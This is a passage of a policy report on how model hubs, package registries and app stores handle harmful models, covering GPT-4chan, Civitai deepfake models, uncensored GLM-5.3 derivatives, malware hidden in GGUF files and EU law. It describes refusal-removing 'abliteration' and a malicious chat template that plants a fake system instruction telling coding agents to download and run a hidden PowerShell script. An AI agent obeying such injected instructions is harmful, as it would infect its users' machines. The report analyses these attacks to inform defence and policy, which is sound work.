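Hugging Face first left the files up but turned off the widget that let visitors try the model in the browser. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, explained in a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database that the model card and Kilcher's video clearly warned about the model's problems. He also thought researchers would learn something from testing the model, which had scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. But he called the experiment itself "pretty bad and inappropriate", according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*.

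The compromise didn't last. A researcher at the AI company Cohere argued that it would be better to remove the weights before they did more harm, since they had already been downloaded over a thousand times. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Hugging Face then blocked all downloads indefinitely and looked for a way to give access only to researchers. The page stayed up with a banner, quoted in *The Strange Saga of GPT-4chan*, that read "Access to this model has been disabled".

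By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, and some had posted copies elsewhere. Anyone determined to get the model could therefore still do so after the block.

Turning off the widget may well have kept more people from using the model than blocking downloads did. Kilcher's video had 143,000 views when The Gradient wrote about it, about 100 times the number of downloads. Most of those viewers probably couldn't have run a language model from its files, but they could have typed a prompt into a working widget.

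### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In early May 2025, Civitai indicated that pressure from payment processors would force it to change its content rules, and some users began saving models they expected to lose. Later that month, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people and gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models. The archivists, who organised on Discord, then worked faster. When 404 Media reported on them in July, their channel had hundreds of members who were still finding deleted models and re-uploading them to Hugging Face.

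The notice period was reasonable for people who wanted to keep harmless models they had made. Two of the re-uploaded models, for example, depicted Vladimir Putin, whom users might want to mock. But it also gave the archivists time to copy the other models, and most of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to Wagner and Cetinic, who had the list of deleted models. 404 Media found over 5,000 of them, about a tenth, on Hugging Face. Both numbers are minimums, and the share may have grown as the archivists kept working. But two months after the ban, most of the deleted models had apparently not reappeared on Hugging Face, the most obvious alternative site. The copies probably included many of the more popular models, because people tend to save the ones they use.

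The copies were also much harder to find than the originals, at least for people who didn't know about the archivists' separate index.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week later, Transformer reported that the models were still up. It also found dozens that openly advertised pornographic use, one of them with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face's policy may not have covered ordinary models of real people, but it plainly covered those advertised for pornographic use. The model of the actress had been on the site for almost five months, so its upload was not a response to Civitai's ban.

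Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model in its article. By 24 July, the company had removed some of them, but others were still available, including a model for making videos of the same actress. Its description referred to a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face had not banned the main uploaders, and Transformer soon found many more deepfake models on their accounts.

Hugging Face removed only some of the models on a journalist's list and left most of the searching to other people, though it had enough information to do much more. Just a few accounts seem to have posted much of the collection, and one of them mentioned the archive in its profile, so staff could have checked everything on those accounts. They could also have checked the site's files against Wagner and Cetinic's list of hashes, which would have found every exact copy.

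The case also shows a limit to pressure from payment companies. The pressure worked on Civitai, but the models moved to Hugging Face, where 404 Media reported no similar pressure.

### The takedown of October 2026

Uncensored derivatives of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with unusual hacking skills, soon appeared. Their makers often call them "abliterated", after a technique that finds and removes the part of a model's internal activity responsible for refusals. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down one of these derivatives, which the user Audnai had uploaded with the words "for offensive cyber" in its title.

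A month later, Stokel-Walker found several similar models on the site. Audnai still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which was gated, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed they had tested it by using it to generate working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types.

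Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. A rule based on advertised purpose would explain why it treated Audnai's two models differently, since only the removed one had "offensive cyber" in its title. But it wouldn't explain why the model advertised with ransomware tests stayed up. Perhaps someone reported the removed model and nobody reported the other, though no public evidence confirms this.

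If Audnai's two GLM-5.3 models were as similar as their titles suggest, much the same tool was still available after the removal, though the advertisement was gone.

GitHub's policy on synthetic media and AI tools sets a broader test. Staff can consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what kind of support its maintainers give. Under this test, a claim about working ransomware would count against a model whatever its title. But a professional tool for testing a hospital's defences might have very similar documentation, so moderators would need to know something about security work.

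### Why copies weaken a removal

10a Labs argues that removing an original uncensored model does little to reduce its availability. Many people use compressed copies made by someone else, which are available in several formats from separate accounts. Because these copies are on Ollama as well as Hugging Face, no single operator can remove them all.

Hugging Face's 2022 terms also treat copies separately. When a user closes an account, the company tries to delete that user's repositories within 90 days, but it does not delete copies that other users have made. Anyone who publishes a repository also gives every other user a permanent licence to copy and change its contents through the site. If the laboratory regretted releasing Heron, it could delete its own page but couldn't expect Hugging Face to delete the redistributors' pages.

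According to 10a Labs, supply is most concentrated among redistributors, because three of them made over half of the compressed copies. Acting against those three would therefore affect more of the supply than acting against three original makers.

One of the three accounts, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models sometime after 10a Labs's data collection. It had posted 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total, and chose models whose names or metadata contained words associated with uncensoring. 10a Labs doesn't report whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the profile and models.

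Triangle104's 936 repositories were copies of the kind that is supposed to keep a model available after the original has gone. 10a Labs uses Triangle104 as an example of why takedowns of original makers fail, but the account's disappearance is a better test of action against redistributors. 10a Labs writes that the 936 copies persist elsewhere, but gives no figures for how many of the models people can still get in compressed form.

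Many of Triangle104's copies probably have substitutes. The redistributor mradermacher converts the same sort of models and had three times as many copies. If nothing else changed, Triangle104's exit left 7,228 copies, and mradermacher's 2,905 went from 36% of the total to 40%.

### How to measure the effect

Nobody seems to have compared downloads before and after Triangle104 disappeared. The number of surviving copies doesn't show how many people switched to them.

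Suppose Triangle104's copies had 100,000 downloads a month, and other accounts' copies of the same models had 200,000. After Triangle104 disappears, the other copies rise to 290,000. Meanwhile, downloads of similar models that Triangle104 never copied rise by 10%. Without the removal, one would have expected 330,000 downloads in total, so the fall is

$$\frac{330{,}000 - 290{,}000}{330{,}000} \approx 12\%.$$

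In this example, the other copies gained 70,000 more downloads than expected, replacing almost two-thirds of the 110,000 that Triangle104 would have had. Every model is still available, but together they had 40,000 fewer downloads than expected. Some of those missing downloads might have come from automatic programs that stopped working, so the number of people who gave up could be smaller.

The same method would work for Civitai's ban, but it would be harder to apply because some uploaders put many adapters into a single Hugging Face repository, and the public counter covers the whole repository. Only Hugging Face could separate the files, using its own logs.

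### What action against redistributors could achieve

The large redistributors may be convenient but not necessary, since at least 1,011 accounts have posted compressed copies of uncensored models. If a large redistributor like mradermacher closed, someone else would probably convert the next popular model within days, but perhaps no one would convert an obscure one. Such a closure could therefore reduce the number of uncensored models in usable form much more than the number of people who use uncensored models.

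It would also remove a lot of harmless material. Closing RichardErkhov's account, for example, would remove about 70 other models for every uncensored one.

Hugging Face could instead ask redistributors to stop converting particular models, since its listed measures already include asking for cooperation. mradermacher, for example, could turn down some of the public's conversion requests. A redistributor might refuse, but one with thousands of models on the site has much more to lose than someone who uploaded a single model.

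### Whether small obstacles are enough

Removing a model from a hub can reduce its use even if copies remain elsewhere, which fits the argument from Kamachee and colleagues that small obstacles reduce harm. When a model's page disappears, links to it in guides and forum posts stop working. Someone who copies the command `ollama run hf.co/anna/heron-gguf` from an old tutorial gets an error if Anna's account no longer exists. People can still share the model over file-sharing networks that no hub controls, but someone who is only curious may not bother to look for it there.

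Obstacles like these should help most when the harm comes from many casual users. If removing a model leads a hundred teenagers to give up on making a fake nude of a classmate, it may spare about a hundred people, even if a thousand other users find a copy. The Civitai ban probably deterred some people in this way, at least those who didn't know about the index.

One capable person is enough to attack a hospital's computers, and that person is unlikely to give up because a download link has stopped working. They could also use the original GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Fasano and colleagues got past most of the time. So the October takedown probably did less to prevent harm than either of the earlier removals, even though it removed the most dangerous model.

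A removal is also more effective if it comes early. Until someone converts a new model to GGUF, people like the nurse can't run it, and Hugging Face has only one page to remove. To act that early, the company would have to disable downloads as soon as it received a serious report and talk to the owner afterwards. That would reverse its usual order and be hard on owners whose models turned out to be harmless.

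## How package registries and app stores handle the same problems

Programmers were installing strangers' code by name long before people did the same with models. A package registry stores reusable pieces of code, called packages. npm is the main registry for JavaScript, and PyPI is the main one for Python. Typing `npm install` and a package's name downloads that package and every other package it needs. Apple's and Google's app stores distribute finished programs to the public. Both companies also make the phones' operating systems, which gives them much more control than a registry has.

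| | npm and PyPI | Apple's and Google's app stores | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before publication | None by staff | Staff and software review apps and updates | None by staff, but software scans files after upload |
| Publisher's identity | An email address. PyPI also requires two-factor login | A legal identity and a fee | An email address. Two-factor login is optional |
| Ranking | Search results | Charts, search results and paid advertisements | Trending list, likes and downloads |
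| Removal | Staff remove malware. npm limits what owners can delete | Staff remove apps and close accounts | Staff disable pages. Owners can delete their own |
| Control after installation | None | The company can disable an app on the phone | None |

App stores are stricter than Hugging Face on most of these points, so their record is a reasonable guide to what a hub would gain by copying them.

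### Review before publication

Apple's staff and software check every app and every update before it appears in the store. Apple rejected 1.93 million of the 7.77 million submissions it received in 2024, or about 25%, according to its transparency report. The most common reason was performance, which covers crashes and unfinished apps, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how much harm the review prevents.

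The number of uploads wouldn't by itself stop a hub from reviewing every model. Hugging Face grew from 2,977,069 public models in June 2026 to 3,273,389 on 26 November, a net gain of roughly 13,000 a week, compared with about 149,000 weekly submissions to Apple. At ten minutes per model, reviewing 13,000 models would take about 2,200 hours, a week's work for about 54 people. The workload would be larger in practice, because the net gain leaves out updates and models that people uploaded and then deleted. Still, a company with $150 million in revenue could probably afford it.

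It is less clear what a reviewer would learn about an AI model in ten minutes. Heron's reviewer could see that it summarises medical notes, but could not try every request that might make it write a threatening letter in a doctor's name.

App reviewers have the same difficulty with image editors. In January 2026, *Broken Promises*, by the American watchdog Tech Transparency Project, reported on apps that could undress women in photographs. The group searched Google's and Apple's app stores for words like "nudify", added apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC, and tested dozens of them on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. It found 64 such apps, 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 38 in both. Google's rules explicitly ban apps that claim to undress people, and Apple's ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material".

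An analytics firm estimated that people had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times and that the apps had earned $117 million. The download figure includes everyone who used the apps to swap faces with a friend or animate a holiday photo, so it doesn't measure how much abuse took place. The group also counted apps that only put women in bikinis.

Some of the apps openly offered to remove clothes, and a reviewer should have caught those. Others looked harmless, including one with over 10 million downloads that let users try on outfits. Its developer told the Tech Transparency Project that the app "should not behave in this way" and quickly released an Android version with stricter checks. A reviewer who uploaded a portrait and tried on a coat would have seen nothing wrong. If an app sends pictures to a model on a server, its developer can also replace the model after the review.

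Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a larger test by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities. Of 155 face-swapping apps, 109 (70%) could make fake nudes, and 16 more refused only some attempts. The share was similar in the AI Forensics tests on Hugging Face, where seven of nine editing models complied. The samples and tests differ too much for a close comparison, but the results show little sign that review before publication gave the app stores a large advantage.

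A general review therefore seems a poor use of a hub's time. A narrow test for one known abuse looks better, because the tester knows what to ask for. The Tech Transparency Project found what the official reviewers had missed using only a picture and a sentence.

### Scanning files for malware

With malware, the harmful instructions are usually in the file, so software can look for them without guessing what the user will do. Many older models are stored in pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a file is loaded. Safetensors, a newer format, was designed to hold weights without any code.

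Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the company scans every file each time someone changes a repository. Its *2024 Security Feature Highlights* lists separate scans for known malware, dangerous commands in pickle files, and passwords that uploaders left in by mistake. Cisco now supplies an improved version of the malware scanner, and VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear beside the files on Hugging Face. When a scan finds something unsafe, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to delete the file.

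A warning may be a reasonable response because scanners raise so many alarms. The security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. A year later, The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Many of those models were probably harmless. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page on a similar tool from JFrog, cautions that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

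Suppose 30 of three million models are malicious, and a scanner catches 27 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 30,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. Blocking every flagged model would take about 30,000 harmless ones offline to stop 27. The numbers are invented, but the problem affects any search for something rare. A warning on a model's page would harm the owners of harmless models much less, but it only helps people who see the page, and a program that downloads the model by name may never show it.

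### Five models that attacked their users

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. All five were GGUF files that their uploaders advertised as uncensored, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026).

Besides the weights, a GGUF file usually contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template can add instructions that the user never sees. The file's header specifies where the weights begin and end, and loading programs ignore anything after the weights.

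An account called Mir2k used both features. It added a Windows program after the weights of two models, where the program didn't affect how the models ran. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the models' original, clean templates with ones that told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Pasting that line into PowerShell would extract and start the hidden program. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

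The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted coding agents. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to carry it out. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

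The "2400+ Victims" in the report's title is misleading because it counts downloads, which Düzgün acknowledges in the text aren't people. The two Mir2k models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, but loading them was not enough to infect a computer. People who downloaded them before 26 November received the hidden program without the line that starts it. One person could also account for several downloads because of how Hugging Face counts GGUF files. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far lower than the number of downloads.

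Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. That count covers only the tricks Düzgün's tool looks for, which are suspicious templates and extra bytes after the weights. Other malware could be hiding in pickle files or ordinary program code. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan covered 572,184 chat templates.

ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the live files. In one of the Mir2k models, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. File size may also have been a problem. KIberblick cites Hugging Face documentation that limits malware scanning to files under 2 GB. A model with 9 billion weights, like one of Mir2k's, takes up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight, so such a limit would exclude most of the copies people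 run.

At least half of the Mir2k trick should be easy to stop. The header shows where the weights end, so a hub can calculate how long the file should be and reject anything much longer. The Safetensors loader already rejects any file whose declared contents don't fill it exactly. Malicious templates are harder to spot because ordinary templates add text too, but few harmless ones would contain a PowerShell command.

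All five models were advertised as uncensored, probably because people who want Heron without refusals usually have to trust a stranger, whereas they can get the standard version from the laboratory. One of Mir2k's titles began with "Huihui", apparently to suggest a connection with huihui-ai, the best-known producer of such models.

### Who is behind an account

Apple charges developers $99 a year and requires a legal name. Google charges a one-time fee of $25 and also verifies identity. Opening an account on npm, PyPI or Hugging Face takes little more than an email address. Mir2k, a new account, created 14 repositories on 22 November alone. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. Anyone who searched for that model on its release day might have found Mir2k's page before the official one.

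A fee and an identity check would make this kind of preparation more expensive and make it harder for a banned uploader to return. But they don't make every developer reachable. When the Tech Transparency Project wrote to the makers of the apps it had tested, several messages bounced. Hubs also depend on hobbyists who use pseudonyms, some for good reasons, and many might not bother to upload an adapter for writing detective stories if they had to submit a passport first.

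Package registries concentrate on protecting accounts from thieves. PyPI has required two-factor login since the start of 2024. It also offers "trusted publishing", in which an automated build service proves which project it is working for, so the maintainer doesn't have to store a long-lived password that someone could steal. Hugging Face's documentation now covers both features. They would prevent a thief from replacing the laboratory's Heron with a poisoned copy, but they would not have stopped Mir2k, which used its own account.

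Hugging Face could verify only the accounts with large audiences. Three redistributors accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models, according to Longpre and colleagues. Checking who runs a few dozen such accounts would take little work and cover a large share of the files people install, without requiring hobbyists to verify their identity.

### What the stores promote

App stores rank apps in charts as well as in search results. *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand* (Carare, 2012) used data from Apple's store to estimate how much a high rank adds to an app's appeal. Customers were willing to pay about $4.50 more for the top-ranked app than for the same app without a rank. The effect fell steeply below the first few places but was still noticeable down to about the fiftieth. These estimates come from a statistical model, not an experiment, so they may partly reflect advertising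 or news that raised both an app's rank and its sales. The dollar figure is also hard to apply to model hubs, where models are free. But the study suggests that a long list influences people mostly through its top few entries.

The stores also promote apps that their own rules forbid. For *Dangerous by Design*, a follow-up in April 2026, the Tech Transparency Project used new accounts to search both stores for seven terms, including "nudify" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each. Of the different apps it tested, 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could undress women or show them in very little clothing.

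Those shares, about 40%, apply to people who were mostly looking for such apps already. The stores could more easily have influenced demand through advertisements and suggested searches. Apple sold the first position for "deepfake" to an app that put a clothed woman's face on a naked body. As the researchers typed, both stores suggested further search terms, some of which led to more undressing apps.

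Hugging Face has promoted malware in a similar way. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a real OpenAI model and copied its model card almost word for word. The repository included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), it was among the top trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it. An early version of the report called those downloads "likely artificially inflated". Whoever inflated them may have bought likes too, since the trending list seems to depend mainly on likes.

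App stores review apps before ranking them. A hub could do this for only the models that are about to trend, keeping a new repository off the trending list until someone had checked it. Only a small number of models reach the top few hundred each day, so a few staff could check them all, and thousands of other uploads would still appear immediately. A person comparing the fake privacy filter with OpenAI's own page would probably have noticed that it came from the wrong account. This seems the most useful practice a hub could take from app review, because the check happens before the hub promotes the file.

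npm also separates promotion from access. Owners can "deprecate" a package that they no longer recommend. According to npm, people can still install it, but they see a warning each time, and if the owner deprecates the whole package, its name disappears from search results. Hugging Face's option of unranking a model is similar, except that staff impose it.

### Limits on deletion

npm's rules on deletion come from an accident in March 2016. Azer Koçulu, a programmer, had a package called kik, and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. npm's staff sided with the company. Koçulu responded by deleting all 273 of his packages, including left-pad, a few lines of code that add spaces to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly through other packages, and many of their developers had never heard of it.

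npm recorded hundreds of failures a minute. Within ten minutes another programmer had published an identical left-pad, but he numbered it 1.0.0, and some widely used packages asked specifically for version 0.0.3. npm's staff had to restore the old version from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

npm then limited what owners can delete. Under the first rules, as InfoQ's *npm package removal policy* (2016) describes them, owners could freely delete a version for 24 hours. After that they had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if other packages depended on it. Today, npm allows deletion within 72 hours as long as no other package in the registry depends on the package. After 72 hours, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have only one owner. Nobody can ever reuse a version number, even after a deletion.

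These rules would need some changes to suit models. If the laboratory deleted Heron, the hospital's fine-tune would still work. But the adapter for detective stories would fail on any computer without a saved copy of Heron, and so would every program that downloads Heron when it starts. A hub's records show which adapters name Heron as their base, but most of the programs that download it aren't on the hub, so recent downloads would be a better test than declared dependents, despite the faults in the download counter.

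The case for letting owners delete their work is also stronger for models than for packages. A laboratory that discovers private letters in Heron's output should be able to withdraw the model the same day, even if that inconveniences many people. npm limits when owners can delete packages, but its staff can still remove packages that break the rules. A hub could similarly let an owner delete a popular model if staff accept the owner's reason.

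Deleting a package from a registry doesn't remove existing copies either. npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* warns that several thousand mirror sites copied each new package within two or three seconds, so anyone who published a password by mistake had to change it. Models are far larger and spread more slowly, so a hub may have a little more time to remove one before it is widely copied.

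### Quarantine

Malicious packages can remain available for a long time. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages that attackers had distributed through npm, PyPI and RubyGems, a registry for Ruby. On average, a package was first publicly reported 209 days after its publication, and the longest gap was over three years. A few very old cases can raise such an average a lot, and the data exclude packages that nobody reported. Detection has also improved since 2019, when the data end.

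PyPI's administrators can now quarantine a project after a credible report, making it impossible to install and preventing its owner from changing it while they keep the files for investigation. If the report turns out to be wrong, they restore the project. In *Project Quarantine* (2024), PyPI's Mike Fiedler wrote that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects since August of that year and restored only one.

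Hugging Face can already disable downloads while leaving a model's page in place, as it did with GPT-4chan. PyPI differs in that its administrators act before the owner can respond. This works because malware reports are nearly always correct. If 139 of 140 reports are correct, only one owner in 140 faces an unjustified interruption.

Quarantining a model before hearing from its owner is harder to justify when the dispute is about how the model is used. If half of 140 complaints about uncensored models were unfounded, this policy would interrupt access to 70 harmless models. People could also use false reports to attack models they disliked. Quarantine suits malware and adapters that openly advertise sexual images of a named person, because the evidence is in the file or on the page. For an uncensored language model with a bland description, it would be fairer to hear from the owner first.

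The Mir2k files went online on 22 and 24 November, and Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories by the 29th. That was much faster than the registries' old average, but mostly because one researcher happened to scan the entire site that week.

### When a stranger takes over a name

After the left-pad incident, anyone could register the package names that Koçulu had abandoned. Volunteers took them within minutes, some using dummy packages only to keep attackers out. npm now adds a placeholder itself when an owner deletes every version of a package that others depend on. Anyone who wants the name has to ask npm, which wrote in 2016 that it would generally agree.

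PyPI protects names less well. When an owner deletes a project, anyone else can normally register its name, though administrators can block particular names. In *Revival Hijack* (2024), JFrog estimated that attackers could take over about 22,000 deleted packages this way, and described a case in which someone had done so.

Hugging Face has had the same weakness. A model's address is an account name followed by a model name, such as heron-lab/heron-8b. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a new model at the old address. They describe two ways this can happen.

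In the simpler case, the laboratory deletes its account and Heron disappears. Programs that load it stop working, so their owners at least know that something is wrong. When a stranger then registers "heron-lab" and uploads a poisoned model called heron-8b, the programs load it and start working again.

In the other case, another company buys the laboratory and moves Heron to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so nobody has to change anything. If the laboratory later deletes its empty account and a stranger registers the name, the redirect stops and the hospital's programs load the stranger's model without warning.

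Saraf and Balassiano tested the reuse of abandoned account names on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which both offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. They registered one such name for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computers. When they deployed the models through the two services, the code ran and gave them access to the machines hosting the models. They then removed the code. On GitHub, they found thousands of projects, including some well-known ones, that loaded models from account names anyone could have registered.

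Google began checking daily for models whose owners had disappeared, and it blocks those models from being deployed. The underlying risk on Hugging Face remained when Saraf and Balassiano published their findings in September 2025. It also applies to the uncensored models that vanished with the account Triangle104. If Hugging Face still releases old names, a stranger could register that name and upload something else to the addresses given in old tutorials.

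Pinning a model's version, much like requesting left-pad 0.0.3, protects users from this. But most people won't do it, and a hub could protect them all by never reissuing the name of an account whose models people had downloaded. Reserving names takes almost no resources, and staff could make exceptions for someone with a good claim. Hubs could adopt this practice more easily than any of the registries' others, because it doesn't require anyone to judge what a model is for.

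### After installation

Google can disable or delete a harmful app on people's phones, including apps that came from outside its store. Apple can stop an app from opening on iPhones by withdrawing its digital certificate. Both companies can do this because they control the operating system. They rarely need to, and an app that they only remove from the store usually stays on the phones that already have it.

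Removal can still affect people who keep an app. After the January report, Apple removed 27 of the apps by the Tech Transparency Project's count, and Google removed 31. Other developers changed their apps. By April, two that had produced nudes in January would produce nothing more revealing than bikinis, and this presumably applied to existing users as well as new ones. Such apps often depend on a server, so a developer who fears removal can add a filter there that applies to everyone.

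A hub has this kind of influence over Spaces, but not over weights already downloaded to a laptop. It also can't rely on other hubs to remove the same file. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious models, KIberblick found that Ollama was still offering a copy of one. The copy's hash matched that of the malicious file, and its page showed 173 downloads. Registries and security companies already share lists of malicious packages, and hubs could do the same with hashes of malicious models.

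Programs like Ollama and LM Studio could also download such a list and check each model before loading it. The list wouldn't catch altered uploads, but it would work quite well as a recall because the copies already on people's computers don't change. The nurse would welcome the check because a hidden program would harm her, but someone using an adapter to make fake nudes of a classmate would turn it off or use a program without one.

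## What the law requires of model hubs

Gorwa and Veale studied model hubs at the start of 2024 and found that the hubs fell between two bodies of law, one for platforms that host posts and videos and one for companies that make AI. The gap has since narrowed, most recently on 2 December 2026, when the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that digitally undress people.

A hub's legal duties still depend mostly on its role. When Heron's laboratory uploads its weights, the hub only stores the file, so the law treats it as a host. A Space is harder to classify because the model's maker trained the weights, the Space's owner wrote the page, and Hugging Face's machines run the model. No court seems to have decided how to divide responsibility among the three.

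### Hosting under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Under the DSA, a host isn't liable for an illegal upload it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it has to act quickly to remove the upload or block access. Governments can't require the host to search everything it stores. The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, which can include a file of weights.

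Every host must let people report illegal content electronically. The notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact address. If a careful host could tell from the notice that the content is illegal, without detailed legal analysis, the host is treated as knowing about it and risks liability if it does nothing. A page with nude pictures of a named woman who objects to them would probably meet that test, but an uncensored language model usually wouldn't, because removing a model's refusals isn't illegal in itself.

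The host must also give the uploader a statement of reasons when it removes a file, closes an account or makes content less visible. Hugging Face would therefore have to explain a decision to remove a model from its rankings, but not a model's ordinary fall down the trending list.

Other duties depend on a hub's size. The highest threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU (MLex, *EU Commission seeks input on Media Freedom Act guidelines for content removal*).

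| Type of service | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any host | Accept notices, decide on them and give reasons for restrictions |
| Public platform, unless it has fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets | Handle complaints, cooperate with outside dispute bodies, suspend repeat offenders and explain its ranking |
| Platform with over 45 million monthly EU users | Assess risks to society every year, reduce them and pay for outside audits |

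Hugging Face has revenue of about $150 million, too much to qualify for the small-company exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act. It reports 18 million users worldwide, which is probably too few for the law's strictest rules to apply, though the law also counts visitors without accounts.

Platforms in the middle group must also give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that specialise in finding illegal content. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026), the platform still has to judge whether the content is illegal. A flagger with a list of hashes could be very useful to a hub that has to sort through thousands of adapters named "Test model".

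The duty to explain ranking bears most directly on which models spread. The DSA requires a platform to describe in its terms the main factors that decide the order in which visitors see items, and why some factors count for more than others. This duty appears to cover Hugging Face's trending list. A hub doesn't have to publish the exact formula, but labeling a list "trending" isn't enough. A hub may still choose a bad ranking as long as it explains it.

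### The AI Act and modified models

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, meaning those who develop an AI model or system and release it under their own name. Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the models are among the most capable.

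The European Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2025. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). In one of the guidelines' examples, a developer uploads a model to a repository that another company hosts, and the developer, not the host, is the provider.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider too if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Suppose Heron's laboratory trained its 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total is

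$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23},$$

and a third of that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. The hospital trains on 3,000 letters of 500 tokens each, three times over, which is 4.5 million tokens and about $2.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations. That is less than a millionth of the threshold. Removing a model's refusals can take even less computing, so these rules put no duties on the makers of almost all the derivatives on a hub.

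The hospital may still have duties for the letter-writing program it builds. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* explains that a company that only builds an existing model into its own product must follow the rules for AI systems, not those for models.

### The EU ban on undressing tools

The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as planned.

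The ban applies to AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such material. It also breaks the ban if it hasn't added adequate safeguards and the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and repeatable result without significant technical changes. The ban doesn't cover tools that only put women in bikinis, because they don't show intimate parts.

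The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from this ban. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that someone who removes the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. The group AlgorithmWatch had warned against making the original developers liable for every misuse by others, because it thought this would hamper research and leave the market to a few large companies.

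It will probably be hard to decide which safeguards are adequate for downloadable image models. The regulation's introduction lists filtered training data, refusal training and output filters as possible measures. Under the same introduction, providers should account for foreseeable ways to bypass these measures without a significant technical change. A user can turn off the filter in Hugging Face's image library with one setting, which does not seem to be a significant change. A developer who releases weights may therefore need to rely more on filtering the training data. Regulators should also consider the open release when deciding which corrections are reasonable.

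### Whether the ban covers hosting

Hosting someone else's model doesn't seem to break the ban by itself. The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines "placing on the market" as making a system available for the first time. The Act calls a company that makes someone else's system available afterwards a "distributor", and the ban doesn't mention distributors. The Act also leaves the DSA's protection for hosts unchanged.

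The ban covers only AI systems, and a file of weights may not be one. An adapter, for example, does nothing without a base model and software to run both. A regulator could reply that the uploader supplies the decisive part of a system and advertises what it does.

The ban can still affect a hub indirectly. If releasing an undressing tool is illegal, a notice about that tool may give the hub knowledge of illegal content, in which case the DSA requires it to act.

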